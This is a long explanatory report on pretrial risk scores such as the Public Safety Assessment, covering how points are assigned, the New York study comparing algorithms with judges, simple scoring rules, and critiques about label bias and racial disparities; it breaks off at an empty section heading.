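# Algorithmic Risk Assessment in Pretrial Release: Does It Reduce Detention and Judicial Bias?

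## Pretrial release and the scores used to guide it

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. Courts in much of the United States give judges these scores soon after an arrest, when the law still presumes the person innocent and nobody has tested the evidence. Supporters say the scores let courts release more people without increasing crime or missed hearings, and that they correct judges' bias. Both claims depend on how bail works and how a county converts scores into recommendations.

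### From arrest to the first hearing

Pretrial procedure differs from state to state. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, where researchers ran a randomized trial of a risk score. Police either gave a person a citation with a court date or took them to jail. Someone jailed on a misdemeanor charge could leave before seeing a judge by paying an amount set by a statewide schedule. Anyone who could not pay, or who faced a felony charge, waited for a first appearance before a court commissioner. A local rule normally required that hearing within 48 hours of the arrest, though people booked early on a Friday waited until Monday.

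*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defense lawyer about the person's job, family and years in the area. In the Utah counties that *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied, the judge had less information and made the first decision from an online file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer.

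The judge can release a person on recognizance, meaning the person promises to return to court and pays nothing in advance (Wisconsin calls this a signature bond). The judge can also set cash bail, which the person must pay or pledge before leaving jail. Either order can include conditions such as supervision, drug testing or a ban on contacting someone. Many states also let judges order detention outright. In Wisconsin, according to Dane County, nobody can be held before trial without a bail amount that would get them out, so the obvious way to keep someone in jail is to set a high amount.

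None of these orders determines whether the person goes home. Some people pay cash bail and leave. Imai and colleagues point out that others stay in jail even when a judge releases them on recognizance, because of an older case or an immigration hold. A study of judges' decisions therefore measures something different from a study of days in jail.

The law recognizes two grounds for restricting a defendant's liberty before trial: flight risk and danger to others. According to the Brennan Center report *Bail Reform and Public Safety* (Craigie and Grawert, 2024), bail served only to bring people back to court for much of US history, and most states began letting judges consider public safety only in the past half century.

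Money bail serves either purpose poorly because it sorts people by how much they can raise. Bail of $1,000 holds a person who can't raise it, however likely they are to return to court, and frees a riskier person who can. Data from Fulton County, Georgia, are consistent with this. DeMichele and colleagues (2023) scored people booked into jail there in 2017 and 2018 on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial score. Nearly 40 percent of those who stayed in jail until their cases ended scored 1 or 2 on its six-point scale for missing court, where 1 is the lowest risk, while about 10 percent of those released scored 5 or 6. These figures come from a summary in *PSA Research*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the group that helps courts use the PSA. Some of the low scorers presumably faced serious charges, which that scale ignores, so lack of money will not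 explain all of their detentions.

Local jails held 450,700 people without a conviction at midyear 2024, 68 percent of everyone in them, according to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026). Some of these people were held for reasons other than awaiting trial. Ten years earlier the share was 59 percent of a larger total, or about 439,000 people, so the unconvicted population did not shrink over the decade even though the total jail population fell somewhat.

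Detention also changes what happens to people afterward. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were assigned by chance to stricter or more lenient bail judges. Detention made defendants more likely to be convicted, mostly through guilty pleas, and less likely to hold formal jobs later. It prevented some crime while they were in jail but led to more after their cases ended, with no clear net effect on crime. Such research helped push states toward reform, and Lowder et al. (2023), in *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, call risk assessment one of the main reforms.

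### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Researchers build a score from a large set of past cases in which the person was released before trial, comparing what the court knew at the time of arrest with what happened next. They assign points to facts associated with missed hearings or new arrests, giving more points to those with stronger links. They then group the point totals into a few bands and check, using cases not used to build the score, that people in higher bands miss hearings or are rearrested more often. However many cases they collect, researchers cannot observe how the people whom judges kept in jail would have behaved if released. They call this the selective labels problem, and it complicates nearly every comparison between scores and judges.

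The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, paid for the PSA's development, which ended in 2013. Its researchers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, including all 94 federal court districts, and tested the result on another 500,000, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment*. They wanted a score that would work anywhere in the country without requiring an interview with the defendant. It uses only age, the current charge and court records. It does not use race or gender, and it counts only adult criminal history.

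The PSA predicts three outcomes. Failure to appear means that a person misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. A new criminal arrest is any arrest while the case is pending, including one by citation or summons, and a new violent criminal arrest is one for a violent offense. These outcomes only approximate the two legal grounds. Someone who forgets a court date counts as failing to appear once the warrant goes out, as does someone who leaves the state, although only leaving the state is flight. A citation for a petty offense counts as a new arrest just as a burglary charge does, whether or not a conviction follows.

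The point weights are public, and this table lists those in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). It has eleven rows for nine factors because two of the factors also appear in a combined form.

| Factor | Points: failure to appear | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
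| Current offense is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Failures to appear in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
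| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Two of the totals then convert to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk.

| Scaled score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| New-arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

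The PSA turns the violent-arrest total into a yes-or-no flag, with 4 or more points counting as yes. In the cases behind the PSA, 4 to 11 percent of people with the flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 1 to 3 percent of people without it, so the great majority of flagged people had none.

Criminal history affects the scores and the flag much more than the current charge does. A 19-year-old with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offense scores 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest. The same defendant gets 3 points toward the flag, one fewer than needed to trigger it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* cites a similar case as a reason many counties add the charge to their own rules.

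Those local rules matter because the PSA produces scores without a recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own rule for converting the scores into a recommendation. PSA documents call this rule a Decision Making Framework or, more recently, a Release Conditions Matrix. Judges, prosecutors and public defenders typically agree on what to recommend for each pair of scores, but the judge in a given case can override the recommendation.

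### One defendant under different rules

Police arrest a hypothetical 30-year-old man for shoplifting. He has no other charge pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction, for which he served no time, and he missed two court dates last year.

For failure to appear he gets 1 point for the conviction and 4 for the missed dates. That makes 5 points, or a scaled score of 5. For new arrest he gets 1 point for the misdemeanor and 2 for the missed dates, so 3 points and a scaled score of 3. The conviction also gives him 1 point toward the violence flag, far too few to raise it. (The PSA's terms forbid courts to do this by hand; they must use software, to avoid slips.)

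The Dane County trial, which enrolled cases from 2017 to 2019, used a single cutoff for ordinary charges. According to *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), the rule recommended a signature bond if both scaled scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise. If a defendant had a 5 on either score, the commissioner received a printout recommending cash bail.

The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* (undated) puts the same pair of scores in the third of five risk levels. It recommends release, on recognizance if the defendant is eligible, with standard supervision, which means a meeting and a phone call each month and a text message 48 hours before each court date. Arizona's version, in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), added the two scores, and his total of 8 meant release under the strictest of three levels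 of conditions.

The rules also differ in how much the recommendation changes when the scores change. If the man had missed one court date instead of two, his scores would have been 4 and 2. Dane County would then have recommended a signature bond instead of cash bail, while New Orleans would only have moved him to a lighter grade of supervision. His estimated risk is the same in every county, but counties differ on how much risk justifies which response, and data on past cases cannot settle that question.

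Dane County no longer uses its cash-bail rule. By 2021 the county was moving to a release conditions matrix, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advises that such a matrix should never include detention or financial conditions. Still, any study of the PSA is a study of the PSA combined with a particular county's rule, so its results may not apply under a different rule.

### How widely courts use them

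Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide. *Implementing the PSA*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, lists about 150 more counties and cities that use it, three of which started in 2026. The group reports hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

Counts that cover every tool are older. *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*, by Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues, used a 2019 survey of a nationally representative sample of counties with at least 25,000 people to estimate that 48 percent used some form of pretrial risk assessment. Among counties above 500,000 people, 72 percent used one or were preparing to. These figures may be a little high, since the survey counted a county as a user if any one of its officials said it was. Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, from about the same time, found that over 60 percent of Americans lived somewhere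 that used such a tool. It also found COMPAS, the commercial score at the center of the best-known dispute over racial bias, in only 11 counties' pretrial systems. More recently, Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025), in *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment*, described courts as increasingly adopting these scores.

### What the two claims require

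In Arnold Ventures' *Laura and John Arnold Foundation Launches PSA to Improve Risk-Based Decision-Making* (2015), the foundation behind the PSA claimed early on that data could make streets safer while fewer people sat in jail, and that a score with a recommendation rule made the system fairer and more consistent. People often treat these claims as one, but either can be true without the other.

The claim about detention is that courts can use risk scores to release more people without increasing crime or missed hearings. This requires the score to predict risk better than the judge does. Suppose a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and already picks the 70 safest. A score can't improve on that choice, and releasing more people will lead to more crime or missed hearings. If the judge often picks wrongly, a good score can help identify people in jail who are safer than some of those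 released. Detention still won't change unless the judge acts on the score and the local rule ties a low estimate of risk to release. In Dane County, for example, a score of 5 would have led to a recommendation of cash bail even if it were perfectly accurate.

The claim about bias concerns who is in jail. In 2024, the jail rate was 566 per 100,000 Black residents and 149 per 100,000 white residents, according to Zeng. That gap includes people serving sentences and reflects arrests and charges as well as bail, so it does not show how much judges contribute. A score can correct judges only to the extent that they treat Black and white defendants of equal risk differently. It also needs a fair measure of the outcome. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, new arrests overstate their crime compared with that of white people, and a score based on those arrests repeats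 the error, a problem researchers call label bias. Even if the score is fair, judges who follow advice to release white defendants but override it for Black defendants will widen the gap. The local rule must also treat groups fairly, because a cutoff that depends heavily on missed court dates or old convictions most affects whichever group has more of them on record.

A county could reduce detention without narrowing the racial gap. For example, detention could fall from 40 to 30 percent of Black defendants and from 30 to 20 percent of white defendants, while crime and missed hearings hold steady. The gap would still be ten percentage points.

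## The case for scores: more release and less bias

Supporters of risk scores start from the narrow purpose of a bail hearing. The judge decides only where the defendant will wait for trial, and the law ties that choice to a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the study behind much of the modern argument, contrasts bail with sentencing, where much more than the forecast matters. A sentencing judge may consider how likely someone is to reoffend, but retribution, deterrence and remorse count too, so a better forecast would not prove the sentence wrong.

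The law in many places is more complicated than that premise. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* notes that judges ordinarily weigh missed court dates and new crime "among a variety of other concerns," and jurisdictions differ on how to balance the two. But the same paper describes a consensus that courts should avoid jailing unconvicted people unless the risk of release is high enough. Supporters can fairly reply that judges can't follow that principle unless they can tell who is high-risk.

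The case for scores also assumes that judges forecast badly and inconsistently. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform*, describe judges working from intuition after short meetings, often by video, with some judges more than twice as likely to demand bail as others. Judges also see how the defendant is dressed and behaves, and these vivid details may distract them from duller ones, such as an old record of missed hearings. Experience may not correct these errors. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call the task intrinsically hard even for long-serving judges, because people reason poorly about probabilities.

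A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. Supporters add that formulas are usually more accurate than people, though the evidence is more mixed than they sometimes suggest. An experiment by Dressel and Farid found that laypeople predicted who would reoffend as well as algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better in the three other datasets they tried. The gap was especially wide when participants, like bail judges, did not learn immediately after each prediction whether it was correct.

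If all this holds, a court that jailed only the people the formula ranks as riskiest could free many others with no increase in missed hearings or crime. Supporters also expect racial gaps to narrow, because a formula can leave out a defendant's race, which a judge can't help seeing. This would happen only if judges' decisions are already biased, which researchers have to measure separately.

### New York City's records

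Kleinberg and colleagues, a team of economists and computer scientists, tested the argument on New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. They published the final version of their paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. About 758,000 cases involved a decision on pretrial release. The team set aside roughly 203,000 of them for a final test and worked with the remaining 555,000, in which judges had released 73.6 percent of defendants. Of those released, 15.2 percent missed court, and police rearrested 25.8 percent before their cases ended.

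New York was one of a few states where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the main algorithm predicts only failure to appear. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, and readers have often taken the word literally. The reported 24.7 percent reduction in crime is a reduction in missed court dates.

The algorithm used about fifty facts, mainly the current charge, the criminal record and past failures to appear. Age was the only personal characteristic among them. The researchers built the algorithm with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has missed court before, and gives each resulting group a risk estimate. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their estimates. This lets the algorithm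 account for combinations of facts, such as an old missed court date that matters more for one kind of charge than another. The researchers trained it on people whom judges had released and tested it on cases it had not seen.

The algorithm's AUC was 0.707, meaning that when it compared a released defendant who missed court with one who didn't, it rated the one who missed court as riskier about 71 percent of the time. The researchers point out that the AUC alone isn't enough to tell whether the algorithm would improve on judges, because that also depends on how well judges rank defendants.

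Judges released more than 90 percent of defendants at the low end of predicted risk, but they also released far more at the high end than one would expect. They released nearly half of the 1 percent with the highest predicted risk, a group whose predicted chance of missing court was 62.6 percent. Of those released from this group, 56 percent missed court and 63 percent had a new arrest.

Judges' decisions don't show whether they misread these defendants or knew the risk and accepted it because they thought jailing an unconvicted person was worse.

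### Comparing lenient and strict judges

The researchers separated the two explanations by comparing judges who release many people with judges who release fewer. This comparison also avoids part of the selective labels problem, which is that there is no record of what jailed people would have done if released.

Suppose two judges in one courthouse each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge prevents four failures to appear.

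Researchers can test the algorithm by ranking the 90 people the lenient judge released and treating the ten riskiest as if they had been jailed. Because the lenient judge actually released these ten, the records show whether each of them missed court. If six did, jailing all ten would have left 80 people free with 12 failures to appear, two fewer than the strict judge had with the same number in jail. If four of those six were among the six riskiest people on the list, the court could have jailed only the top six and matched the strict judge's result with four fewer people in jail. Jailing ten of the 90 at random would have prevented about two failures, so this strict judge has some skill, but less than the algorithm.

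For this to work, the judges must see similar defendants. In New York, a case went to whichever judge was sitting that day. The researchers compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and found no sign that defendants' characteristics varied with the judge's leniency.

They then sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had detained the riskiest defendants first, all its extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12 percent, but only a third did. The rest came from across the risk range, including people with very little chance of missing court. A high threshold for jail would not by itself explain this pattern.

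One possible flaw is that the algorithm's results depended on the lenient judges' skill. These judges may have noticed signs of risk that the data missed, and jailed the riskiest defendants before the algorithm chose among the rest. The defendants they released would then be safer than their records suggested, and a model trained only on them would predict too few missed court dates among people released by stricter judges. The team trained such a model, and its predictions were about right for every group.

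They also built a model that predicted how likely a judge was to jail a defendant with a given charge and record. Its training data included nothing about who later missed court. Jailing defendants in order of that predicted likelihood, highest first, worked better than the judges' actual decisions, even though the judges saw the defendants and heard things the data left out.

The table compares both rankings with the judges. All figures are relative to the most lenient fifth of judges, and extra jailing is in percentage points of all defendants.

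| Judges | Reduction in missed court | Extra jailing by the judges | Extra jailing needed, ranked by risk | Extra jailing needed, ranked by the model of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 9.9% | 6.6 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Middle fifth | 13.7% | 9.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Fourth fifth | 20.6% | 13.5 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| Strictest fifth | 30.7% | 22.3 | 11.2 | 16.6 |

The strictest judges jailed about 39 percent of defendants. By these figures, a court that started with the lenient judges' decisions and added detentions in order of risk would have matched the strictest judges' rate of missed court dates by jailing about 28 percent. As far as I can tell, this comparison doesn't rely on guesses about how jailed people would have behaved if released, so it is strong evidence that scores can reduce detention.

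The model of judges' decisions outperformed the judges because it kept their habits and dropped their case-by-case departures from them. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever caused the departures, perhaps mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise. Averaging many judges' decisions might also beat any one judge, just as a crowd's average guess beats most individual guesses, so the team built separate models of individual judges with at least 5,000 cases. Those models also outperformed the real judges. The data don't cover mood or appearance, so the study shows that the departures did not help, but not what caused them. Judges varied most in their treatment of high-risk defendants, jailing some and treating others like low-risk cases. In a later reanalysis reported by Courthouse News, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic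 mistakes about risk.

### Re-ranking every defendant

The study's best-known numbers come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants by risk and the court jails them strictly in that order, starting with the highest risk. Judges had actually jailed some of the defendants the simulation releases, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if freed. The researchers assumed that each of them would have missed court at the same rate as released defendants with similar records.

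Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264, and 113 missed court. If the judges had jailed the same number by predicted risk, about 85 would have missed court, a reduction of 24.7 percent. Or they could have jailed about 153 people, roughly 42 percent fewer, with the same 113 missing court.

The second result, the one that matters for detention, depends more on the filled-in outcomes. If judges jailed people partly because of real warning signs outside the data, those people would miss court more often than released people with the same record. To test how much this could matter, the team looked at the share of defendants the most lenient judges had released at each level of predicted risk. They kept the forecasts unchanged up to that share and raised the predicted rate of missed court for anyone released beyond it. If those extra people were twice as likely to miss court as predicted,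 jailing could still fall by 35 percent. If all of them missed court, it could fall by 19 percent, which is less than half the headline figure but still a large number of people.

A national version of the analysis used data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of those counties let judges consider public safety, so the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. It could have cut the combined rate of these outcomes by 18.8 percent without jailing more defendants, or cut jailing by 24.5 percent without raising that rate. The data did not identify judges, so the team could not repeat the comparison of lenient and strict judges.

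### Who would be in jail

The New York simulation provides some separate evidence for the claim about bias. The researchers calculated the racial make-up of the jailed group under several versions of the rule, each jailing the same number of people.

| Rule | Reduction in missed court | Black share of jailed | Hispanic share of jailed | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | – | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
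| Algorithm, one ranking for everyone | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% |
| Algorithm, held to the judges' racial shares | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, same release rate for each group | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% |
| Algorithm, held to the lower of the judges' share and the share of all defendants | 22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 80.4% |

Black people made up 48.8 percent of all defendants and Hispanic people 33.2 percent, which is why equal release rates produce those shares.

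The plain algorithm, which had no information about race, did not narrow the racial gap in detention. The shares imply that judges jailed about 31 percent of Black defendants and 16 percent of those who were neither Black nor Hispanic. The algorithm would have jailed about 32 and 15 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues regard the change in the jail's make-up as very small, and it is, but the gap would have widened slightly, when it should have narrowed if replacing judges' choices with a formula corrects bias.

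The gap in release rates closes only when someone adds a rule about race. The court must then rank each group separately, so a Black and a white defendant with the same predicted risk could get different decisions. This reduces accuracy very little, since missed court appearances still fall by 23 percent. The law may be a larger obstacle, because researchers who work on such rules themselves describe the use of race in these decisions as legally problematic.

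Later summaries tend to blur this distinction. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes the New York work as showing that simple models can beat judges while reducing both incarceration and racial disparities. The algorithm was not simple, and the racial results in the table come from a simulation that kept the jailing rate unchanged. A court that used the algorithm to jail 42 percent fewer people would probably free many Black defendants, but the gap between racial groups could persist.

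### Objections to the simulation

Judges may care about things the algorithm ignores. For example, a judge may release someone likely to miss court to keep jail space for someone likely to hurt people. Kleinberg and colleagues tested their rule on more serious outcomes and found that it did better than judges did. With the same number of people in jail, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court cut new arrests by 11 percent and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13 percent. When they trained the algorithm on those three offenses instead, it cut arrests for them by 57 percent and still slightly reduced missed court dates.

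The researchers had less to say about jobs and families, which their data did not cover. A judge might release a parent or someone with steady work despite some risk. The researchers responded indirectly, citing a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave bail guidelines to eight of 16 judges. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines, and the researchers argue that they would not have done so if they had already been balancing everything correctly. This argument is weak because judges may follow official guidelines out of deference, or to avoid blame if a release goes wrong.

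The objection about facts only the judge sees is harder to dismiss, because a courtroom contains information that a database lacks. Besides the worst-case calculation, the team looked at judges who released more freely in some groups of cases than in others. If favorable signs outside the data explained the extra releases, those defendants should have missed court less often than their records suggested, but they didn't. The team also found that most of the reduction in missed court came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore on record. This is stronger evidence that scores improve forecasts than that they can reduce detention.

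The researchers also tested two other possible reasons that judges released risky people. One was that full jails forced them to, but the gains barely changed when the algorithm was held to the judges' release rate in each borough and quarter. The other was that judges meant to hold some people but set bail too low. That can't explain the release of people who had no money to post as a condition, and the riskiest of them were similarly risky.

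The New York research algorithm also differs from the tools courts use. The PSA adds up points for nine factors, while the New York algorithm searched for patterns among about fifty in local data. The researchers reply that logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors much as a points table does, also beat the judges. The machine-learning algorithm's gain was 25 percent larger, so logistic regression delivered about four-fifths of the benefit. But the regression still learned from detailed local records, which a national score does not have.

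New York's history complicates that reply, because the city's judges already had a score during the study, a six-item checklist from a nonprofit, the Criminal Justice Agency. It recorded whether the defendant had a phone, a local address, a full-time activity, earlier warrants, open cases and someone coming to court in support. The checklist was only modestly predictive. In one year, 11 percent of people arrested for felonies missed court, compared with 16 percent of those it did not recommend for release. Judges gave it limited weight, and they made the errors found in the study even with the checklist in front of them. The agency later supported the University of Chicago Crime Lab in building a new algorithm for the city, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two of the study's five researchers, acknowledge.

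All the simulated gains also assume that judges follow the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only pilots could show the real effect, which could be smaller than simulated if judges overrode the algorithm badly, or larger if they overrode it well. Trials with real judges have since tested this.

### A rule with two factors

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, argue that a judge could get most of these gains from a rule short enough to remember. That would make the gains available to the many courts that could not use a complicated algorithm. They used 165,000 nonviolent cases that a large city's prosecutor handled between 2010 and 2015, again in a place where judges could legally consider only the risk of flight.

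Their method picks a few predictive facts, fits a regression to them, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. An early version used five facts, including unstable housing and the type of defense attorney. Unstable housing predicted missed court dates, but counting it would have penalized people for being poor. After talking with the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and past failures to appear.

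| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or older | 0 | | |

One version of the rule sets bail for anyone with more than 3 points and releases everyone else on recognizance. The 30-year-old shoplifter with two missed court dates gets 5 points, so he would face bail. If he had missed only one date, he would get 4 points and still face bail. If he were also 31, he would get 3 and be released.

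Judges had released 69 percent of defendants on recognizance. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would have released 79 percent, while the rate of missed court appearances would have fallen from 13.3 to 13.0 percent. The share facing bail would have fallen by about a third, from 31 to 21 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel put the reduction at 30 percent. The rule did nearly as well as models using all 64 facts in the data.

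The judges' decisions help explain how so little information could be enough. They released 46 percent of defendants in their twenties with two or more missed court dates, who score 5, and only slightly more, 52 percent, of those over 50 with one missed date, who score 2. Some judges released more than 90 percent of defendants, while others released just half. Applying any sensible ranking consistently would remove much of that variation.

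The estimate still depends on filling in outcomes for people the judges treated differently than the rule would have. As a check, the researchers ran it separately on each judge's cases. Some judges had agreed with the rule almost 80 percent of the time, so the records already showed most of the outcomes the rule would have produced in their cases. The estimated rate of missed court dates was 12 to 14 percent for these judges, the same as for the others.

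The paper sometimes uses "detain" both for setting bail and for keeping someone in jail, but setting bail for a third fewer people would not necessarily put a third fewer in jail. Of the defendants for whom judges set bail, 45 percent eventually got out. The rule would spare many of them a payment or a bondsman's fee, and some of them days in jail, but its effect on the jail population depends on who could already pay.

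### Who defends scores now

Goel and Corbett-Davies made a measured case for scores in 2018, calling their advantages theoretical and citing a Virginia experiment in which defendants were more likely to be released when pretrial agencies had a score. They stressed that a high score need not lead to bail, since a text reminder or a ride to court might work better. To reduce racial bias, they preferred scores that predict missed court dates over scores that predict arrests, because courts record missed dates directly, which avoids the label bias in arrest data.

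In the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), Lisel Petis urges states to require a validated score at the earliest bail decision, in place of schedules that set bail by the charge alone. Some states let jail or pretrial staff release eligible people before a judge sees them, and a score could speed up those routine releases.

Petis recommends risk scores on the condition that a score is never the only basis for detention and that each jurisdiction tests it on its own population, both at the start and periodically afterward. Petis argues from the presumption of innocence, public safety and the cost of jail, and does not claim in the recommendation on risk scores that they correct racial bias.

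## The case against scores, and the view that policy matters more

Petis would accept scores that each court tests locally and that never decide detention alone, but many civil rights groups oppose scores even under those conditions. In July 2018 more than 100 organizations signed a joint statement urging courts not to use risk scores before trial. They objected to courts adopting scores as a substitute for ending money bail, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. The signers also set out six principles for limiting the harm wherever courts kept using scores, including a full hearing, with lawyers and evidence on both sides, before a court detains or supervises anyone. The Intercept reported in 2020 that the foundation behind the PSA had agreed with many of these principles.

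In 2019, 27 researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton signed an open letter against using scores to reduce jail populations. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had spent years encouraging courts to adopt scores, withdrew its support in February 2020. It had expected judges to release more people once they saw data showing that most people succeed on release. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) reports that release rose significantly in some places but not in many others, and that racial disparities persisted in both. The institute had always opposed using scores to decide detention, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring. The statement shows that a well-informed supporter lost confidence in scores, but it contains no figures that would measure their effect.

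### What counts as risk

Opponents object first to what the scores predict. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, who organized the researchers' letter, write in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* that many tools define flight and danger too broadly to match the risks judges must consider by law.

The Intercept followed a man in Kentucky who entered a treatment center after his release and missed a court date while there. The court issued a warrant and set bail at $1,500. If he were arrested again, the PSA would add points to his score for the missed date, even though he had not fled. Other people miss court because they have the wrong date, can't find child care or are in a hospital or another jail.

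The letter's signers make a similar complaint about arrests. They point to decades of research finding that police and courts treat Black and Latino people more harshly than white people for the same conduct, at every step from arrest to sentence. Vanita Gupta of the Leadership Conference said that arrests may reveal more about police and prosecutors than about the people arrested, according to Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018). The signers conclude that no technical fix can solve these problems. That is a strong conclusion, since a score for missed court dates depends much less on police than a score for arrests does, and researchers can try to measure the size of any distortion.

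Secrecy adds to the distrust. The PSA's weights are public, but courts refused many of the Media Mobilizing Project's requests for information about their tools, the group's Hannah Sassaman told The Intercept. In some places, defense lawyers never see the score.

### Mayson's mirror

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson traces the racial objection to prediction itself, though she does not draw the opponents' conclusion from it. Her argument covers every kind of prediction, including a judge's hunch. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past, because anyone who predicts assumes that the future will repeat the past unless someone intervenes. If Black people were arrested more often than white people in the past, anyone who accurately predicts arrests will predict more of them for Black people.

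She then considers three remedies that critics propose. One is to remove facts that correlate with race, such as parts of the criminal record. But if the predicted event is more common in one group's data, a tool that still predicts it well will show the difference. Removing enough facts to hide the difference makes the predictions less accurate.

Others would adjust the results so that each group gets the same share of high scores, or the same false positive rate. If arrests exaggerate the difference in crime between groups, some adjustment would be justified. But choosing its size requires knowing how much crime each group actually commits, which is usually unknown. If the groups' true rates differ, equal results require ranking people within their own racial group, so two people with the same estimated risk get different treatment. The version of the New York simulation that equalized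 release rates worked this way.

The remaining remedy is to reject algorithms. Mayson thinks this is likely to make matters worse, because judges predict the same events from the same criminal records and add their own biases. She compares the algorithm to a precise mirror and the judge to a cloudy one. Anyone can check a public points table, but a judge may not know why a defendant seemed dangerous.

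Mayson admits that the evidence for the accuracy of formulas is "not watertight." She also lists dangers specific to formulas. Judges may defer to a number because it looks scientific, and a flawed tool can do damage on a much larger scale than one flawed judge. If a court adds a score to a judge's impressions instead of replacing them, the racial effects of both may compound. This last concern matters a great deal in practice because American courts almost always use scores this way.

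She proposes changing what courts predict and how they respond. If serious crime is the risk that matters and no fair data on it exist, courts have no basis for predicting it, and should not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. Where the data are fair, courts should respond to risk with support if possible, and restrain defendants only when necessary. Scores could help direct that support. For example, a defendant who scores high for risk of missing court might get a ride to the courthouse. Racial differences in scores would do less harm if high scores led to help.

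Opponents of risk scores want courts to make far fewer predictions of any kind. On its page *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the Leadership Conference asks courts to release most accused people without a score and to detain someone only as a last resort, after a thorough adversarial hearing. Colin Doyle, one of the letter's organizers, told The Intercept that such hearings help partly because they make it laborious to jail someone, which is now often the default. Sakira Cook of the Leadership Conference said courts could safely release 95 percent of accused people, but that is an advocate's estimate. Judges at the remaining hearings would have better evidence, but they would still have to rely on their own judgment to guess what a defendant will do.

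### When the predicted event is rare

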